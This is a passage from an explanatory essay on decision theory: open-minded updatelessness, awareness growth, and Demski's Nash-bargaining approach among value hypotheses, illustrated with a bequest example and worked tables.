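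Macé and colleagues have the agent judge from its current, more aware perspective, but they are discussing beliefs. If that perspective includes the agent's current values, every change of values becomes a reason to choose the policy again. Ines, having read the welfare essay first, could say she should have chosen a policy of buying only nets. She would be combining an early prior with late values, like the agent in the sketch Ngo started from, and the order of her reading pile would again determine where the money goes.

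Restricting the rule to new ideas helps, because she knew about both essays when she wrote the card. But she still has to distinguish becoming aware of something new from wanting something different. Steele and Stefánsson (2022) offer a way to do this in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, where they treat L. A. Paul's transformative experiences as cases of awareness growth. A new parent, for instance, may discover a kind of tiredness that she hadn't known existed, in which she can still function reasonably well.

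Their advice to someone evaluating an outcome that she can't yet fully describe is to ask how a person with her present preferences and beliefs, but with greater awareness, would evaluate it. If she is unsure what that person would think, she can take an average:

v(o) = Σ P(v₊) × v₊(o), summed over the value functions v₊ that she might have once she is more aware.

Here v(o) is the value she should give outcome o now. The formula assumes that she will certainly become more aware and change in no other way, that her probabilities for events will stay the same, and that she doesn't mind which of these value functions she ends up with. Suppose Ines thinks, before the leaflet arrives, that there is a 20% chance that some consideration she can't yet name will lead her to rate the nets at 10, and an 80% chance that she will keep rating them at 60. She should then rate them at 50 now.

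Steele and Stefánsson think she should defer only to future selves who are more enlightened. If a change will produce "an entirely different self", she has no reason to defer to it. Ines could apply this to the leaflet. If she already thought that suffering was bad wherever it occurred, but had never pictured an insect suffering, the leaflet shows her what her own standard implies. If she cared about people because they were people, it gives her a different standard. She may not be able to say which is true, because people often have no settled view about how far a standard extends until they meet a case that tests it.

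Macé and colleagues point to related discussions of ontological crises, in which an agent's picture of the world changes so much that it no longer contains the things the agent valued. For example, someone might resolve to always do what is best for people's souls and later conclude that there are no souls. A closed-minded agent is then like the player whose planned move turns out to be illegal. It could follow the nearest rule that still makes sense, perhaps by caring about people's minds or characters. But the old rule doesn't determine which is nearer, because its author never had to tell them apart.

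### A leaflet from the organ builder

Suppose Ines now learns that the leaflet came from the firm that hopes to build the organ. The firm would have sent it whether or not insects matter, so the leaflet's arrival is no evidence that they do, though its contents might still be true.

The rule for setting open-minded priors is useful here. Ines asks what probability she would have given the insect hypothesis if she had thought of it herself that morning, before anyone tried to sell her an organ. The firm's photographs of dying mosquitoes then shouldn't raise that probability, though in practice they may well do so, since she has to estimate her earlier opinion after seeing them.

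The rule offers less protection when the firm selects which ideas she hears. The firm has good reason to tell her about mosquitoes but no reason to mention that its bellows are made of sheepskin. Even if each idea it gives her is sound and she gives each the right weight, its choice of ideas would still lead her to choose the organ. Her best remedy is to ask the net charity what the leaflet leaves out.

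The firm's profit doesn't show that Ines has lost anything, though. Alice does worse against the ordinary driver because he changes his behaviour when he predicts that she will swerve. But whether mosquitoes matter doesn't depend on Ines's policy. If the organ really scores 72.5 and splitting scores 65, she gains by moving the money, even if others gain too. Her position would be more like Alice's if someone learned that she now cared about insects, bred a tank of them, and threatened to poison them unless she paid. The best policy from the start might then be to care about insects but refuse such demands.

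She still can't easily tell whether she has made a discovery. Her own conviction is no better evidence here than it was with the essays. She would have better evidence if the case for insects also persuaded people who had heard the replies to it first, and people who stood to lose by accepting it. If there is no truth about insects for those people to discover, their agreement shows only that her new concern doesn't depend on the firm's salesmanship.

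### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

An open-minded agent might decide to commit itself to its current policy, whatever it conceives of later. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if open-mindedness takes more computation, others respond differently to a closed-minded agent, or the agent believes that staying open could give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.

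An agent that had to rebuild its prior after every new idea might need a lot of computation, though this matters little for Ines, who has one bequest to consider. Other people's responses could matter more. A closed policy may be easier to predict and so make a more effective commitment. For example, a firm that knew Ines ignored leaflets would have no reason to print one.

The fear of acquiring preferences one doesn't endorse matters far more for values than for beliefs about opponents. Alice wants to avoid a crash both before and after she thinks of the driver who always dares, so she can welcome the thought. Ines doesn't now endorse caring about insects, and she won't endorse any moral discovery before she makes it. If she refuses to consider any idea that could give her a preference she doesn't yet endorse, she will reject every discovery as well as every trick.

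She could instead guard only against preferences she would reject even if she were more aware. She would then need to estimate how often new ideas improve her values and how often they corrupt them. Suppose she would gain 20 points from a discovery and lose 30 from a corruption. Staying open is worthwhile if more than 60% of the new ideas she would come to accept are discoveries.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest estimating the value of the unexpected from similar decisions in the past. They contrast this with a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, which treats unexpected things as always bad. They note that surprises in a career change may be moderately good or moderately bad. Past changes of values are a less useful guide. Someone who has extended her concern to a new class of beings will probably see this as progress, but she is judging by her new values. Someone whom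 the organ builder had merely manipulated might be just as content with how her values had changed.

Macé and colleagues leave this question for later work because answering it requires a model of an agent's current beliefs about the beliefs it will have after its awareness grows. Ines would also have to decide whether to close her mind to new ideas without knowing what they were. If she decided on the morning she wrote her card, insects could affect the decision only through whatever allowance she had made for ideas she couldn't yet name.

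## Can possible values bargain over the policy?

When value hypotheses are nosy, an updateless agent can completely ignore one of them even after seeing that it is true, as Demski's machine does when it makes rainbows for people who value puppies. To fix this, Demski proposes in *Geometric UDT* choosing the policy as if the hypotheses were negotiating and none would accept less than it could get without a deal. He presents this as an explicit model of some of the ideas behind open-minded updatelessness.

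### Nash's bargaining solution

Suppose Alice and Bob can earn $100 by working together. Working alone, Alice would earn $20 and Bob $40, so they gain $40 by cooperating, but they have to agree on how to share it. In *The Bargaining Problem*, published in 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains. If Alice gets a and Bob gets b, and money is all they care about, they should maximise

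(a − 20) × (b − 40), where a + b = 100.

Gains of $20 each give a product of 400, while gains of $30 and $10 give 300. So Alice should get $40 and Bob $60.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four plausible conditions. It never selects an agreement when another would be better for both people, and it treats people in identical positions alike. Its answer doesn't change if we remove options they wouldn't have chosen, or if we change the units of one person's utility. Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that the first condition can be replaced by the requirement that both people gain from the agreement.

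The condition about units is useful here because Ngo could find no canonical way to add up the utilities of an agent's possible later selves, and Nash's rule doesn't need one. If we count Bob's gains in cents instead of dollars, every product becomes a hundred times larger, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already applied the rule to people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, with the theories taking the place of Alice and Bob.

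### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's agent first splits its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. It then works out a fallback policy, π_b, which is what an agent that updates would do. Finally it chooses the policy π that maximises

Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)], multiplied over all hypotheses Hᵢ,

where E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of π if Hᵢ is true. The bargaining is a metaphor, since the agent does the whole calculation itself. Demski says he used Nash's solution mostly out of habit and would consider others. For the fallback, he suggests an agent that conditions and then maximises expected utility, or one that picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probabilities and acts on that. Either way, a hypothesis has more control over the fallback as it becomes more probable.

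The agent should consider only policies that are at least as good as the fallback under every hypothesis about what humans value. The fallback itself qualifies, so the agent always has a policy to choose. If humans value puppies, they will do at least as well, in expectation, as they would have with a machine that simply learned what they wanted.

In the nosy example, the fallback is to make what humans turn out to value, which scores 100 if rainbows are the true value and 90 if puppies are. Always making rainbows would score 200 and 0, so the bargain rules it out because the puppy score falls below 90. No policy beats the fallback on both scores, because more rainbows mean fewer puppies. Keeping both scores from falling requires making exactly one universe's worth of each.

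The bargain ranks all the policies that do this equally. The machine could make the good that humans value, or the other one, or it could fill half of each universe with each good. It could also toss a coin before checking which world it is in, and fill both universes with rainbows on heads or puppies on tails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard ranking such a lottery equal to an even split as a fault in Nash's solution, because someone who wants to divide a charitable budget between two causes usually won't be just as happy to let a coin toss decide which cause gets all of it. So the bargain prevents the machine from ignoring puppies, but gives it no reason to learn what humans value.

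A slight preference for one's own world changes this. Suppose each hypothesis counts goods in the other world at 95% of their value. The rainbow hypothesis would then need more than one rainbow in puppy-world to make up for each one lost in rainbow-world, and the puppy hypothesis would need more than one puppy in rainbow-world for each one lost in puppy-world. No trade can satisfy both, so the machine makes what humans value, whereas an ordinary updateless agent would still make rainbows in both worlds.

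The agent must also rule out losses explicitly, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Making the opposite of what humans value now scores 95 and 85.5, which is 5 and 4.5 below the fallback. The product of these losses is 22.5, while the fallback's product is zero. Demski's formula, taken literally, would therefore choose the opposite policy, although it is worse under both hypotheses. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* pointed out the general problem and thought it easy to assume away.

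### A trade that helps both

The possible gains from bargaining are larger when each good is easier to make in the world where the other is the true value. Suppose the machine can make either 100 points' worth of rainbows or 180 points' worth of puppies in rainbow-world, and either 200 points' worth of rainbows or 90 points' worth of puppies in puppy-world. Each hypothesis again gives the two worlds equal weight.

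| Policy | If rainbows are the true value | If puppies are the true value | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans turn out to value (the fallback) | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | Not allowed |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | Not allowed |
| Make the opposite of what humans value | 200 | 180 | 100 × 90 = 9,000 |

The machine makes the opposite of what humans value, which doubles the policy's score under both hypotheses. In rainbow-world, it fills the universe with puppies even though the people there love rainbows, and in return they get a universe of rainbows in a world that doesn't exist. This benefits them only if their values are as nosy as the example assumes, meaning that they care that much about what happens in other possible worlds. If each hypothesis counted only its own world, the same policy would score zero under both, and the bargain would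 exclude it.

### The honest prior and the fair prior

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. Demski appeals to complete class theorems, which imply that such a policy maximises expected utility under some prior. With two hypotheses, we can plot each policy's scores as a point on a graph. If the agent can mix policies by tossing coins, the points fill a region with no dents, and a Pareto-optimal policy lies on its outer edge. We can draw a straight line that touches the region at that point without cutting through it. The line's slope gives a weight for each hypothesis, and we can scale the weights to sum to one and treat them as the probabilities in the prior.

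Demski calls the resulting probabilities a fair prior, and the probabilities the agent actually believes its honest prior. Suppose the machine in the trading example has an honest prior of 80% for rainbows. By that prior, always making rainbows is best, with an average of 240, against 196 for making the opposite of what humans value. Bargaining still leads to making the opposite, which is the policy an ordinary updateless agent would choose if it gave rainbows a probability between about 31% and 64%.

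Demski accepts this departure from the honest prior because that prior might lead the machine to ignore the correct hypothesis even when the evidence for it is overwhelming. But the bargain loses 44 points by the machine's honest estimate. If the machine judged its design by that estimate, it would choose to become an ordinary updateless agent.

The fair prior alone can't replace the bargain, either. In the earlier example, where no trade was possible, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19. Every policy then averages about 94.7, so an agent that knew only its fair prior could still choose to always make rainbows and ignore puppies.

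Demski also offers a version in which the agent raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability before multiplying. With its actual probability of 80% for rainbows, the machine in the trading example would fill puppy-world and a fifth of rainbow-world with rainbows, and make puppies in the rest of rainbow-world. This scores 220 and 144. The scale of a hypothesis's gains doesn't affect the choice, because multiplying them all by ten changes every policy's product by the same factor. Improbable hypotheses therefore don't get extra weight when gains are smaller than 1, which one commenter had worried about.

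The exponents also prevent the agent from changing the result by listing a hypothesis more than once. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, splitting a hypothesis with a 50% probability into four copies at 12.5% each makes no difference, because x^α × x^β = x^(α+β). Without the exponents, four identical copies of the rainbow hypothesis and one puppy hypothesis would lead to the same 220 and 144, whatever their probabilities.

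The number of decisions the agent bargains over at once still matters. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one, and much more strongly favours using the money to reduce extinction risk. A common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless, and much more strongly opposes killing.

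If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, Nash's solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which averages 0 under both theories. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer to average the theories' scores on a common scale, partly because nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime together. An ideal updateless agent chooses its whole policy at once, but a person would have to decide which choices to include in the bargain.

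### Would it help Ines?

The bargain suits Ines's original problem. Without a policy, she would follow whichever essay was on top of the pile, which we can take as her fallback. If the welfare essay is right, the fallback scores 50 on average, because the money is equally likely to go to nets (worth 100) or the organ (worth 0). If the promise essay is right, it averages (20 + 100) / 2 = 60. Splitting the money scores 80 either way, a gain of 30 or 20 over the fallback, and no other use of the bequest gives a larger product of gains. She therefore has a reason to write her card without first deciding how likely each essay is to be right. If she were an ordinary updateless agent and gave the welfare essay an 80% chance, she would spend everything on nets, for an average score of 84.

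The bargain would also protect her from the clause in the will that offered a second bequest to someone who would never let an essay change her values. Suppose, as before, that the essay that persuades her is always right. If the will has no such clause, she scores 80 by refusing to learn and 100 by following her convictions. If she treats the clause's absence as a separate hypothesis, the bargain rules out refusing to learn, however large the second bequest.

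Demski asked whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World, where lizards reward agents that would refuse to pay Omega. It can't with the fallback he later chose. An agent that updates already refuses to pay, so the fallback earns it the lizards' full reward. Because paying Omega would lose that reward, the bargain forbids it, even if Lizard World is very unlikely. The bargain limits the influence of strange worlds that reward departing from the fallback, but protects those that reward following it.

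### Paying Omega twice

Even without lizards, how the agent divides its prior can determine whether it pays. It pays Omega if it treats the fair coin as part of a single hypothesis, because paying then gains $4,950 on average. If it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses, it refuses, because paying costs $100 under tails and brings nothing in return. Demski noticed this difficulty when he first suggested bargaining in 2024. The heads branch has nothing to offer the tails branch, though he thought an agreement to sometimes pay might be part of a larger deal.

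He gave a small example of what such an agreement might look like. You have $500, and a single coin toss determines what Omega offers on each of five visits. If the coin lands tails, you may pay $100 at each visit, and if it lands heads, you receive $10,000 for each time you would have paid on tails. You choose the number of payments that maximises the product of your final wealth on heads and your final wealth on tails.

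| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under the bargain, the best policy is to pay exactly twice. An ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times, averaging $25,250 rather than the $10,400 from paying twice. The bargain favors fewer payments because each one takes a larger share of what remains in the tails branch. Two payments are still best even when the prize is $1 million a visit.

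Demski wanted to show that a bargain might not give the two sides of a fair coin equal weight. In this example, the weights are extremely unequal. An agent that maximised its average wealth would be willing to stop at two payments only if it gave heads a probability of 1/101, at which every number of payments gives the same average.

The example also depends on a fallback of $0 in each branch. An agent that updates would refuse every time and keep its $500, whichever way the coin landed. If that is the fallback, even one payment leaves the tails branch worse off, so the bargain allows none. The agent will pay zero, two or five times, depending on the fallback and on how it divides its prior. Demski's argument for bargaining doesn't settle which division is right.

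### Exactly opposed values

One pair of opposed hypotheses can stop the bargain from working. Suppose the machine in the trading example also considers it possible that statues are good, or that they are equally bad. Any change in the number of statues raises the score under one of these hypotheses and lowers it under the other, so both gains must be zero. Making the opposite of what humans value then has a product of 100 × 90 × 0 × 0, which is no better than the fallback's. The machine no longer has a reason to make a trade that would double both the rainbow and the puppy scores, even though the trade wouldn't change the number of statues. Making the statue hypotheses very improbable doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

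Researchers who study fair division face a similar problem when somebody is bound to get nothing. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) follows a convention from Caragiannis and colleagues, which first maximises the number of people who get anything of value and then maximises the product among those people. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) adapts the rule to cases where some divisions are ruled out, much as policies that leave a hypothesis below its fallback are ruled out here. Under this rule, the machine would make the trade, since two hypotheses gain and the two about statues lose nothing. But a policy that helped three hypotheses slightly would beat one that helped two enormously, and listing the same hypothesis several times would again change the result.

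The convention doesn't help if the trade lowers any hypothesis's score. Suppose the prior includes a hypothesis on which puppies are bad, with scores exactly opposite to those of the puppy hypothesis. The trade raises the puppy score from 90 to 180, so it lowers the opposite score from −90 to −180 and is not allowed under the bargain. Demski recognises that if the prior is so broad that it includes the exact opposite of every utility function in it, no policy can improve on the fallback for all of them. He expects machine learning to produce such priors often.

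He suggests that the agent might then bargain only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which its designers would choose so that it almost certainly included human values. This would presumably exclude Ngo's lover of pain. But the designers would have to choose the coalition using only what they already believed, before the machine had learned what humans value. If they left out the true hypothesis, human values would lose the protection that the bargain was meant to provide.

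### Values nobody has thought of

A value that nobody has thought of yet isn't in the prior, so the product includes no gain for it, and the fallback doesn't protect it either.

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a kind of bargaining that would at least allow for a reserve. Each moral theory starts with a share of the person's resources in proportion to their credence in it, and the theories then trade. If Ines gave a 5% probability to "something I haven't thought of", she could leave $5,000 of the bequest in the bank. But she couldn't trade with that share, because she wouldn't know what it was supposed to buy.

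When someone thinks of a new value, Demski's agent can add it to the list and work out the bargain it should have made at the outset. The added value can then have a large effect on the result. Under the insect hypothesis, nets are worth nothing, the organ is worth 90, and splitting the money is worth 20. If Ines's fallback is still to follow whichever essay is on top, it scores 45 on average under this hypothesis. Splitting the money would leave the insect hypothesis below its fallback, so the bargain now rules out the policy it recommended before the leaflet arrived.

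This doesn't depend on how probable she thinks the insect hypothesis is. As an ordinary open-minded agent, she would keep splitting the money if she thought the hypothesis very unlikely. In the bargain, even a probability of one in a million would be enough to rule out her card. The organ builder would only have to convince her to add the possibility that mosquitoes suffer to her list, even if she still thought it improbable.
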